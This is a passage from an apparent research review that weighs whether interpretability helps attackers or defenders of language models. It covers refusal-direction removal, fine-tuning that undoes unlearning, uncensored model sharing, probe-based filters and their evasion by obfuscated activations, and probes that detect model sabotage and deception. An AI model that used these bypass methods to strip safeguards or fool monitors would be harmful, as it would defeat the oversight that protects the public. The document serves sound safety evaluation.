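In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) started from the open-weight language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They applied eight unlearning methods meant to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology and saved eight versions from each. Another team's version brought the total to 65. They also took nine existing variants of the same model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything.

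Five of their eleven attacks changed only the input. The other six changed the model itself. Two disturbed its activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. None of the eleven used a concept located inside the model or any other explanation of how it works. Even the two attacks on activations used an automated search to find disturbances that worked. The results therefore estimate how well the best attack without interpretability works, which is the term that the uplift formula subtracts.

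To judge the unlearning itself, the researchers combined two measurements:

$$\text{score} = \frac{[A(M) - A(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{A(M) - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, $U$ is average performance on tests of general ability, $M$ is the original model and $M'$ is the model after unlearning. A score of 1 means that accuracy fell to the 25 per cent expected from guessing and general ability did not fall. Subtracting the second bracket keeps a model that has lost its general ability from scoring well. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the best version from each method.

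| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| RMU + LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
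| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |

The best prompt attack raised the unlearned models' scores by 1 to 14 points. Tampering raised every score by more than 30 points, except TAR's. If the original model's 70 per cent is a rough ceiling, an interpretability method could have added about 4 points more than tampering did against representation rerouting, and 13 more against RMU. It could have added far more against TAR, which is designed to resist fine-tuning. But the TAR model could hardly write a fluent answer, so an attacker would do better to start from the original model.

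Fine-tuning undid the unlearning quickly. With six of the eight methods, a single training step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. One step is too little to teach a model biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model. Che and colleagues say their fine-tuning took no more than 16 steps, although their list of runs includes a few of 25 and 50.

They also examined how well success with one kind of attack predicts success with another. Across the 65 models, correlations between the results of different prompt attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. Correlations involving tampering were weaker and more varied. Three components accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in all eleven attacks, so many of the attacks probably exploit related weaknesses. Fine-tuning on hazardous material was somewhat less related to the other attacks. A model can do well against every prompt and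 still fail after brief training, as happened with representation rerouting.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, on 60 of the 65. All the models descend from one original and most are successive versions of each other, so these are not 65 independent trials. Fine-tuning also beat the five prompt attacks on all eight variants trained to refuse.

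Attackers have also been able to use fine-tuning against closed models wherever the company sells it. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, February 2025) reported that fine-tuning took one open-weight model and three closed ones from almost complete refusal to harmfulness scores above 80 per cent. The models tested are now far behind the best ones. Today's hosted services may screen training data or outputs more strictly, so the result is weak evidence about them. No company screens how people fine-tune open-weight models they have downloaded, and those models have become much more capable.

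### Removing a direction compared with fine-tuning

Removing a refusal direction is the interpretability method most likely to have helped attackers. People can make the edit permanent by changing the model's weights, then share the edited model like any other.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared this edit with fine-tuning. They estimate how dangerous a model is in practice as

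$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

where accuracy comes from a test of hazardous knowledge and compliance is the rate at which the model goes along with dangerous requests. The "safety gap" is the increase in $E$ when somebody removes the safeguards. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of the test correctly and its compliance goes from 5 to 90 per cent (invented figures). Then $E$ goes from 0.03 to 0.54. The gap they measured widened as models grew from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, presumably because larger models know more that is worth refusing to say.

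The edit took less computing than fine-tuning, because it involves no training, and it better preserved the quality of answers to harmless questions. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, altered the same two models by three methods, each of which removed nearly all resistance to harmful requests. Imitation fine-tuning harmed general ability the most, while removing a direction harmed it very little. The third method, fine-tuning with rewards, slightly improved one of the two models' performance on ordinary tests. Comparing the edit with imitation fine-tuning alone would therefore overstate the edit's value.

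Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) make a rougher comparison in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, using models that people had already put online. They sent 55 harmful prompts to each of a dozen fine-tuned models and a dozen models with a direction removed. The fine-tuned models answered 77.6 per cent of the prompts without refusing, compared with 20.6 per cent for the models they came from. The edited models answered 68.0 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for their originals. The gains, 57 and 55.5 points, are practically the same. The samples are small and the starting models differ, but these results don't suggest that removing a direction succeeds more often than fine-tuning. Any advantage it has must be in cost, the skill required or the quality of the resulting model.

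### What people share and use

Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 language models without working safeguards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in data up to July 2025. About three quarters were compressed copies, which run on cheaper computers. Among the rest, 1,620 came from training or fine-tuning, about three times as many as the 548 that came from removing a refusal direction, the interpretability method. Another 744 came from merging models.

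The most downloaded of these models, with almost 20 million downloads, never had any moderation, so nobody had to remove its refusals. That matters for uplift, because a criminal who is content with an older or rougher model doesn't need to attack anything. *Malla* (2024), an earlier study of criminal chatbot services, traced some services to uncensored open models and others to OpenAI's older hosted models, which they used without any special prompt.

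The balance between methods has since changed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their refusals deliberately removed, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies. A program that automates the removal of a refusal direction appeared in November 2025 and accounted for 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026. Output rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338, and the number of people or groups producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

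This is the best evidence that interpretability research has produced something people outside research want. But it is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and an AI model sorted the entries without a human check. A fifth of the originals gave no indication of the method used. The refusal direction had been public knowledge for over a year when the program came out, so the jump followed the automation more closely than the discovery. An equally convenient program for fine-tuning might have had a similar effect.

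More models did not clearly lead to more use. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend such models. About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. But the acceleration began in mid-2025, months before the program existed, and coincided with easier ways to install the models. One family of models already in circulation powers 30 per cent of the applications, mainly because it is easy to install. The count stopped in March 2026, which may have been too early to show any effect of the program on applications.

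How people use the applications is harder to establish. 10a Labs classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues, counting more narrowly, found that 14 of 229 on the same site (6 per cent) were malicious. They also found 52 websites running on uncensored models, most of them for sexual role-play, and 32 listings on three underground forums, some advertising help with hacking. So people build criminal or abusive services on these models, but the counts do not show whether a listed service harmed anyone. Nor do they connect any particular fraud or break-in to a model or to the method that removed its refusals.

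Image generators give a clearer case of misuse, and interpretability seems to have played little part in it. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 add-ons on one site for generating pictures of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Creators had tagged 80 per cent as products of low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and trains a small correction:

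$$W' = W + BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are long and thin. If $W$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, while a correction of rank 10 holds only 80,000. The add-on is a small file that anyone with the generator can attach. Making one takes a modest set of photographs and less than an hour on a consumer computer.

Of about 2,000 such models examined more closely on two sites, 96 per cent depicted women. Many had labels suggesting sexual use, which is probably more common than the labels indicate because the sites prohibit sexual images made without consent. Nobody can count the abusive pictures, because people make them on their own machines and might use one download to make none or thousands. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys that document harm, including one in which 13 per cent of British teenagers had experienced a sexual deepfake, but it isn't possible to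 tell from such surveys which generator made the image.

These add-ons mostly train a generator to produce a new face, so there is no safeguard to locate. Localization could speed up the training a little, as it did for Zarei and colleagues, but the training is so short that this would save only minutes.

### The best case for uplift

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Removing a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
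| Access | An account with a service is enough | The weights, or a service that sells fine-tuning (Murphy and colleagues) | The weights (Dombrowski and colleagues) |
| Cost | Nothing for a handwritten prompt, up to 25,600 passes through the model for an automated search (Che and colleagues) | 1 to 50 training steps to undo unlearning (Che and colleagues) | No training, and less computing than fine-tuning (Dombrowski and colleagues) |
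| Skill | From typing a request to running a search (Che and colleagues) | Ready-made tools exist (Lin and colleagues) | Knowledge of model internals until late 2025, little since (10a Labs) |
| Average change on five ability tests | None, as the weights stay the same | Imitation: 3 and 18 points lost. Rewards: 3 gained and 3 lost (Kabir and Tiganj) | Less than 1 point either way (Kabir and Tiganj) |
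| Reach | Open and closed models | 1,620 shared language models by July 2025 (Lin and colleagues) | 548 by July 2025 (Lin and colleagues), with output rising fast since (10a Labs) |

The argument for substantial uplift rests on the last column. An automated edit costs little, needs no written examples of harmful answers and leaves the model almost as able as before. Suppose $C$ is the cost of altering a model, $q$ is what the altered model is worth to each user, and $N$ people download it. The edit's advantage over fine-tuning is then roughly

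$$(C_{\text{tune}} - C_{\text{edit}}) + N\,(q_{\text{edit}} - q_{\text{tune}})$$

The edit saves money only once, but everyone who downloads the model benefits from its better quality. If the edit saves $500 and each of 10,000 users gets a model worth a dollar more (invented figures), the gain in quality is worth twenty times the saving. For shared models, then, the uplift comes mainly from the edit doing little damage to the model, and the low price that the ethics statements discuss is secondary. The difference in quality could be considerable when the edit is compared with careless imitation training, but it may vanish when the comparison is with fine-tuning with rewards, as it did on one of the two models that Kabir and Tiganj tested.

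Automation also widens the choice of models without refusals. In 10a Labs' data, one producer used the program to modify models from 72 families in 79 days. Fewer than half of the program's users stopped after a single model, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of those who fine-tuned. Someone who wants a particular new model without refusals is therefore more likely to find one already made. This most helps people who could not have fine-tuned a model themselves and would otherwise have settled for an older one.

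Nothing comparable exists yet for the other safeguards, because SAE-Audit needs the original model and tools such as *MarkNull* strip watermarks without access to the generator. No one has measured an advantage over ordinary prompting from using knowledge of a refusal circuit to write prompts.

### How far behind the open models are

The edit requires the weights, so it can unlock at most the capabilities of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, that model was about three months behind the best public closed model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a combined index and counts back to the day a closed model first reached it. The gap was 93 days for the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

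Both figures leave out models that companies have not released, so the gap to the frontier may be greater. The gap in a particular dangerous skill may also be larger or smaller than the gap on a general index. Many people who remove refusals work with models well below the frontier. In 10a Labs' data, 41 per cent of the models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop or gaming computer.

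An attacker can therefore choose between the newest model, whose refusals a prompt may or may not get past, and a model a few months older with no refusals left. The gap delays misuse but doesn't prevent it. If a closed model becomes able to do something dangerous in January, a company relying on the gap has until about April or May before outsiders can download an open model with a similar ability and edit away its refusals. This assumes that the gap stays the same and that developers of open models don't keep the ability out of their training.

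### An experiment that would measure uplift

An evaluator could randomly assign teams to two groups and give every team the same open-weight model, hardware, budget and deadline. Both groups could prompt and fine-tune the model freely, but only one would also receive the interpretability method and its code. To keep the test safe, the evaluator could first train the model to refuse a harmless subject, such as gardening, and ask the teams to make it answer questions on that subject well. The evaluator would need to compare these trained refusals with real ones, since refusals trained in quickly may be easier to remove.

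The outcome should be compliance multiplied by accuracy, as in the safety gap, so that a team cannot score well with a model that complies but gives nonsensical answers. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' average scores. The evaluator should measure it at several budgets, and separately for novices and experts.

The size of such a trial depends on the smallest uplift worth detecting. A common rule of thumb for the number of teams in each group is

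$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of results between teams and $\delta$ the difference to detect. With a spread of 20 points, finding a 10-point uplift takes about 64 teams per group. Finding a 2-point uplift takes 1,600, which nobody is likely to pay for. A trial of realistic size could therefore detect a large uplift, but it could not confirm the claim in many ethics statements that the added risk is marginal.

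Some of the control group will already have heard of the refusal direction, so the evaluator should log what each team runs or test an unpublished method. A third group could receive the same software with random directions, which also sometimes break refusals, to separate the value of the located direction from the value of a convenient program. Finally, people who did not help make the altered models could use them for ordinary work and rate them without knowing which method produced each one. Their ratings would supply the quality difference $q_{\text{edit}} - q_{\text{tune}}$, which success rates do not measure and which matters most once a model is shared.

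## Defences and audits built on interpretability

Defences built on interpretability have to pass the same test as attacks, which is how much they add to the best alternative at the same cost. For defences the false alarms have to match as well, because a filter could catch every harmful request by blocking everything. Let $D$ be the share of harmful requests a defence stops, $c$ its cost and $f$ the share of harmless requests it blocks. The defender's uplift is then

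$$\text{uplift}_{\text{def}} = D_{\text{internals}}(c, f) - \max_r D_r(c, f)$$

where $r$ ranges over defences that ignore the model's internals, such as text filters and ordinary safety training. Nearly all the evidence comes from language models, because companies already use probes to protect them.

### Anthropic's probes

Anthropic guards its Claude models with classifiers, which are separate language models trained to recognise requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs less, because a probe does the first check using activations that Claude already computes.

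At each token $t$ the probe joins the activations from all layers into one long vector $\psi_t$ and computes a score. Because one odd word can produce a high score, training uses the average over the last 16 tokens:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad \bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

The training labels cover whole conversations, but the probe has to judge a conversation while Claude is still writing. Two conversations may share a harmless first page, after which only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 per cent estimate on that page. To avoid this, the researchers weight the error at each position by

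$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight concentrates. If a conversation had only three positions, with scores of −4, −4 and 2, and $\tau = 1$, the last position would get 99.5 per cent of the weight. The harmless beginning then hardly counts. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets the same heavy weight, so training punishes it severely.

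The probe takes very little computation to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it needs 377,000 operations per token on an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

Researchers compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers, using about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to break the safeguards. Each was set to block 0.1 per cent of ordinary chats from a public collection. The probe missed about 1.4 per cent of attacks, fewer than the smaller classifier and slightly more than the larger one, but it raised more false alarms on harmless science questions.

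Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. The probe's outputs overlapped less with the text classifiers' outputs than those did with each other, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. This is the study's best evidence that activations contain useful information that a text classifier misses.

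In the final system, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system decides whether to block them using a weighted sum of the two scores (55 per cent probe, 45 per cent classifier). The table compares this system with three earlier ones that used only text classifiers. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

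| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

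The fall in compute from 27.8 to 3.5 comes almost entirely from the probe. In the third system, the small classifier processed all traffic and accounted for 77 per cent of the compute. The probe uses almost no compute, so replacing the classifier with it removes nearly all of that share. The probe also passes on only 5.5 per cent of traffic, compared with about 10 per cent for the small classifier, so the expected compute is $27.8 \times 0.23 \times 0.55 \approx 3.5$.

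The table gives much weaker evidence that the probe made the system harder to break. At the third system's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48 per cent of the time. The two systems also guarded different Claude models. On this evidence, the defender gains an eightfold saving at roughly equal protection, with slightly more refusals. That saving can still improve safety, because a company can then afford to check all its traffic.

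### Google's probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tackled a harder problem, which was to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. These closely resemble requests from people who defend computer systems. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, found that a simple probe failed badly on long prompts. It averages a score over all $n$ tokens:

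$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

Suppose ten alarming tokens each score 5 and all the others score 0. The average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens, but only 0.0005 in a prompt of 100,000. The researchers therefore designed a probe that takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest one:

$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

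Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is a learned weight for how much the token matters. The windows help limit false alarms. A different design that kept only the highest single-token scores flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts.

The table compares the error rates, in per cent, of the simple and windowed probes with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to act as a filter.

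| | Simple probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed long attacks | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed attacks over several turns | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
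| Missed known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Missed machine-written disguises | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Weighted total | 6.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The weighted total counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all users are harmless. By this measure, Flash is slightly better than the windowed probe but costs more than 10,000 times as much. Flash Lite, a cheaper language model, had a higher total error of 3.7 per cent. A defender who can spend only what a probe costs would otherwise have no language model, so nearly everything the probe catches counts as uplift.

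A combined system uses the probe's answer when the probe is confident and sends the remaining prompts to Flash. Sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, although the error bars were wide. Google used these findings when it added probes to Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence, as the bottom rows of the table suggest.

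Neither company needed to explain how its model represents harm, because a monitor, unlike an edit to the model, can use any signal that correlates with harmful requests. Anthropic's probe worked best when it read every layer, so the researchers gained nothing from narrowing the signal to one layer.

Changing the model's task during probing can also improve detection. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds an instruction to classify the request, then probes the activations that follow. This consistently helped on benchmarks that were not used to train the probe. Even a meaningless choice between A and B improved the probe's ranking of requests, while naming the real criterion mainly reduced errors at low false-alarm rates. It is still unknown why the meaningless choice helps.

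### Rules built from readable features

A probe's score gives no reason for blocking a request. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, a system later renamed ConceptGuard, tried to supply one. They trained an SAE on a language model with one billion parameters and found 134 features that responded to meaningful content, out of 8,192. Their best rule blocks a prompt if at least eight of these features are strongly active on the same token:

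$$\text{block if, for some token } t, \quad \sum_{r=1}^{134} \phi_r(t) \ge 8$$

where $\phi_r(t)$ is 1 if feature $r$ exceeds its threshold on that token and 0 otherwise.

The rule caught 78.8 per cent of harmful prompts but also blocked 21.6 per cent of harmless ones. A small version of the text classifier Llama Guard caught 39.2 per cent and blocked no harmless prompts. Their false-alarm rates differ so much that this comparison can't show that the rule is an improvement. Llama Guard might catch far more if it were allowed to block a fifth of harmless prompts. No commercial service could tolerate blocking that many. Each of the 134 features responded to several kinds of harm, so the rules explain less than their form suggests.

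### Repairing one weakness

Someone who runs a private copy of a model can leave out a probe as easily as a content filter. Defences for open-weight models must therefore change the weights. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou and colleagues, 2024) did this by training a model to redirect the internal states that lead to harmful answers, so that it does not produce them. Che and colleagues tested this method under the name representation rerouting and found that it resisted prompts but not tampering.

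Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, addressed a much narrower problem, in which a model that refuses a harmful request sometimes complies after a small grammatical change that leaves the meaning intact. They looked for the attention heads behind this failure and trained the model to refuse without relying on those heads.

They first compared requests for which the change defeated the model's refusal with requests for which it did not. For every connection from component $u$ to component $v$, they estimated how much of the difference in the model's behaviour passed through it:

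$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \Delta z_u \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\,(\text{input of } v)}$$

Here $\Delta z_u$ is the difference in $u$'s output between the two versions of a prompt, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the change in the model's answer. The sum averages the gradient over $m$ steps from one version to the other. The researchers kept the heads that mattered only when the attack worked.

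Next they froze the model and trained a set of multipliers $s$ for the output $H$ of each of those heads, giving $H' = H \odot s$, so that the model refused the reworded requests. Finally, they held the multipliers fixed and fine-tuned the whole model on refusals:

$$\theta' = \arg\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x;\, \theta, s)\right]$$

Suppressing the faulty route forced the model to learn another way to refuse. The researchers then removed the multipliers and kept only the new weights.

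Park and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on two data mixtures, in which refusals made up 5 or 30 per cent of the examples. Each cell below gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of difficult but harmless requests that the model refused.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuning, 5% refusals | Fine-tuning, 30% refusals | ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 / 28.9 | 21 / 50.8 | 3 / 80.3 | 8 / 66.8 |
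| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 / 12.9 | 47 / 38.8 | 0 / 98.5 | 8 / 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 / 70.5 | 0 / 89.0 | 0 / 94.9 | 19 / 88.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 / 43.5 | 21 / 57.9 | 8 / 91.8 | 9 / 69.2 |

The two mixtures allow a rough estimate of uplift. If the results of intermediate mixtures fell on a straight line between them, fine-tuning that matched ASGuard's protection would refuse harmless requests more often than ASGuard does, by about 5 points on Llama, 18 on Qwen and 20 on OLMo. So knowing the heads helped on these models. On Gemma, the lighter mixture stopped the attack completely with about as many false refusals as ASGuard, but the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 72.2 to 43.1.

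The heads mattered to some extent, since switching them off lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads. ASGuard also helped against attacks it had not trained on. On Llama, the success rates of two other published attacks fell from 15 to 1 per cent and from 30 to 15 per cent. Its main drawback is that it refuses two thirds of difficult harmless questions, which is a large loss of usefulness for closing one gap, even if ordinary fine-tuning does worse.

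Circuit breakers stopped the same attack completely on Llama, but the model then refused 84.8 per cent of the harmless requests. On the other three models, circuit breakers lowered the attack's success by only 2 to 8 points.

### Spreading refusal across the network

If a model's refusals depend on a few neurons, a developer can either guard those neurons or train the model to refuse without them. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, using a method called distributed safety alignment (DSA).

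DSA first ranks neurons by how much they support refusal. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the model's error in producing a refusal, and $a_i$ the activation of neuron $i$. Setting that activation to zero should change the error by roughly $-a_i\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial a_i$, so the score is

$$S_i = \text{average of } \max\left(0,\; -a_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_i}\right)$$

over many harmful requests and token positions. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3 scores 0.6, which means that refusals should get worse without it. A neuron whose removal would help refusals scores zero.

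The researchers switch off the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons and retrain the model to refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones. At each step they also switch off a random 15 per cent of the remaining activations, to keep refusal from depending on a new small group of neurons. After training, they switch everything back on.

A short calculation explains the random part. Suppose neuron $j$ contributes $c_j$ to the model's tendency to refuse. Switching off a random share $p$ of the contributions, and scaling up the rest to compensate, leaves the average total unchanged but gives it a variance of

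$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2$$

The sum of squares is 100 if one neuron contributes 10, but only 10 if ten neurons contribute 1 each. Training penalises high variance because it makes refusals fail often, so training favours spreading the contribution across ten neurons. An attacker who removes one of the ten then removes only a tenth of the tendency to refuse, rather than all of it.

Xie and colleagues tested this by removing about 3,700 of the neurons most important to safety from each model. In one test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images as well as text, gave 24 unsafe answers out of 313 with DSA, 152 with ordinary safety training, and 106 with SafeNeuron, an earlier neuron-level defence. For the text model Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 9, 245 and 183, in the same order.

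Knowledge of the neurons accounts for only a small part of that improvement. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on refusals without switching anything off, or used only one of DSA's two steps, the models gave between 21 and 38 unsafe answers. Locating and disabling neurons therefore prevented a further 12 to 29 unsafe answers out of 313, or 4 to 9 percentage points. This is useful, but much smaller than the full difference between 245 and 9.

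DSA did spread refusal across more neurons. To weaken refusals by a set amount, an attacker who kept searching for the most important neurons had to remove 183 from the original model and 8,004 from the DSA model. On a standard test, the DSA model refused only 4.8 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 4.0 per cent for the original, and its general ability did not suffer.

But when attackers removed a refusal direction, the method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024, DSA only reduced the number of unsafe answers from 299 to 289 on Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama-3.2-3B, it reduced the number from 133 to 17. Many neurons can contribute to the same direction, so spreading refusal across neurons doesn't necessarily spread it across directions. No test included an attacker who could fine-tune the model.

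### How long the answers took

Defenders have answered the narrower weaknesses fairly quickly. Park and colleagues published their repair in 2025, the same year the attack appeared at a conference. DSA, which responds to a neuron-level attack, appeared in August 2026, the same year that attack was presented at a security conference. Anthropic published its previous classifiers in 2025 and their replacement in January 2026, after testing the replacement on a month of real traffic.

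The refusal direction has been public for longer, and DSA, published more than two years after it, stops attackers from removing it on one of the two models tested. The delay in protection is also longer than the gap between publication dates, because a repair protects nobody until developers use it.

Automation may speed up the development of defences. Kramár and colleagues had an AI system generate and test about 2,500 probe designs, and the system closed roughly half the gap between a standard design and the best possible one. Attackers can automate their searches too, so faster research does not obviously favour either side.

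### Audits

An internal audit is useful when it finds a weakness that ordinary testing misses. SAE-Audit, for example, brought erased objects back in image generators that had passed prompt tests. Auditors can also check whether a repair worked for the intended reason. After applying ASGuard to Llama, Park and colleagues traced the attack through the model again and found that only one of the original heads still took part. A lower attack success rate alone could not have shown whether the model had gained a new route to refusal or simply refused more often.

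Other audits look for misconduct by the model itself. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes to detect sabotage and deception. The probes outperformed every text monitor that saw only the model's actions, at a fraction of the cost. However, they can be no more accurate than the model's beliefs, so they would miss harm that the model does not recognise. False alarms may also be a problem in practice. Auditing a model before release is also difficult because nobody understands well how its internal states change when it takes on different personas.

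### Evading the monitors

Anyone who relies on activations as evidence has to expect attackers to disguise them. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) showed that an attacker can get harmful behaviour from a model while its activations look harmless to a monitor. The audit *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) cites this paper.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested a probe on one layer and a separate text classifier against prompt injection (instructions planted in a model's input). With a threshold that allowed 5 per cent false alarms, the probe caught every ordinary attack and the classifier caught 62.5 per cent. An attacker with white-box access then designed an input to evade the probe. The probe's catch rate fell to 47.5 per cent, while the classifier's fell only slightly, to 60 per cent.

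This supports the usual reply, which is to use several kinds of safeguard together. If the two detectors made their mistakes independently, the attack would get past both with probability

$$0.525 \times 0.400 = 0.21$$

so together they would still catch 79 per cent. The price would be up to twice as many false alarms. Real detectors don't fail independently, and an attacker who targeted both at once might do better. Cunningham and colleagues' finding that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes is encouraging, but they measured it on attacks that people had already collected, not on attacks designed to beat the combination.

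The attacker's access matters as much as the number of layers. The attacker in this test could read the model's activations and the probe's score, which a customer of a hosted service cannot see. A provider can also retrain a probe with little compute when somebody finds a way round it. But if the provider publishes the guarded model's weights, attackers can practise on their own copy.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

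A developer can avoid competing with attackers over a model's internals by never teaching the model the dangerous skill. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained on the unfiltered data.

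The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent. Filtering therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.2-point improvement, or about a sixth. The rest of the improvement probably came from general progress in programming, since finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill as fixing one. A developer could remove more only by making the model worse at the work people want from it.

Filtering may work better for knowledge that has few legitimate uses, such as particular steps in making a weapon. It is also durable, as Tse and colleagues pointed out, because attackers would have to teach the model what it never learned. To compare filtering with ASGuard or DSA, researchers would need to know how much hacking data and computing it takes to bring the released Kimi model from 81 back to 90.5 per cent, which they cannot work out from Moonshot's two scores.

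### What would show that defenders gain more

Measuring attack and defence separately can't show which side gains more, because each side responds to the other. An evaluator would have to test all four combinations of attack and defence on the same model, with equal budgets and the same limit on false refusals. The table gives invented attack success rates.

| | Defence without internals | Defence with internals |
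|---|---|---|
| Attack without internals | 40% | 15% |
| Attack with internals | 60% | 30% |

Defenders gain more from interpretability than attackers do if attacks succeed less often when both sides use it than when neither does. In this example, attacks succeed 30 per cent of the time when both sides use it and 40 per cent when neither does. Most papers on defences report the figure in the top right corner, here 15 per cent, which exaggerates the benefit because the attackers have not adapted.

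Whether interpretability research helps attackers can depend on how defenders use it, as the prompt-injection test shows. The text classifier missed 37.5 per cent of attacks when neither side used the model's internals. A defender who replaced the classifier with the probe would miss 52.5 per cent once attackers adapted. A defender who used both might miss only about 21 per cent, although a fair comparison would allow the classifier alone to raise as many false alarms as the two together.

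The evaluator should also account for the delay before the defence arrives. Suppose attackers use a finding at once and defenders take a year to respond. With the invented figures, attacks succeed 60 per cent of the time in the first year and 30 per cent afterwards. If the number of attempts stays constant, the average success rate since the finding takes three years to fall back to the original 40 per cent. A service that responds in a month would reach that point after three months. Attacks on copies of an open-weight model that nobody updates would continue to succeed 60 per cent of the time, so for those models the evaluator would need to count how many people still use the old version.

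## Publishing, withholding and disclosing interpretability findings

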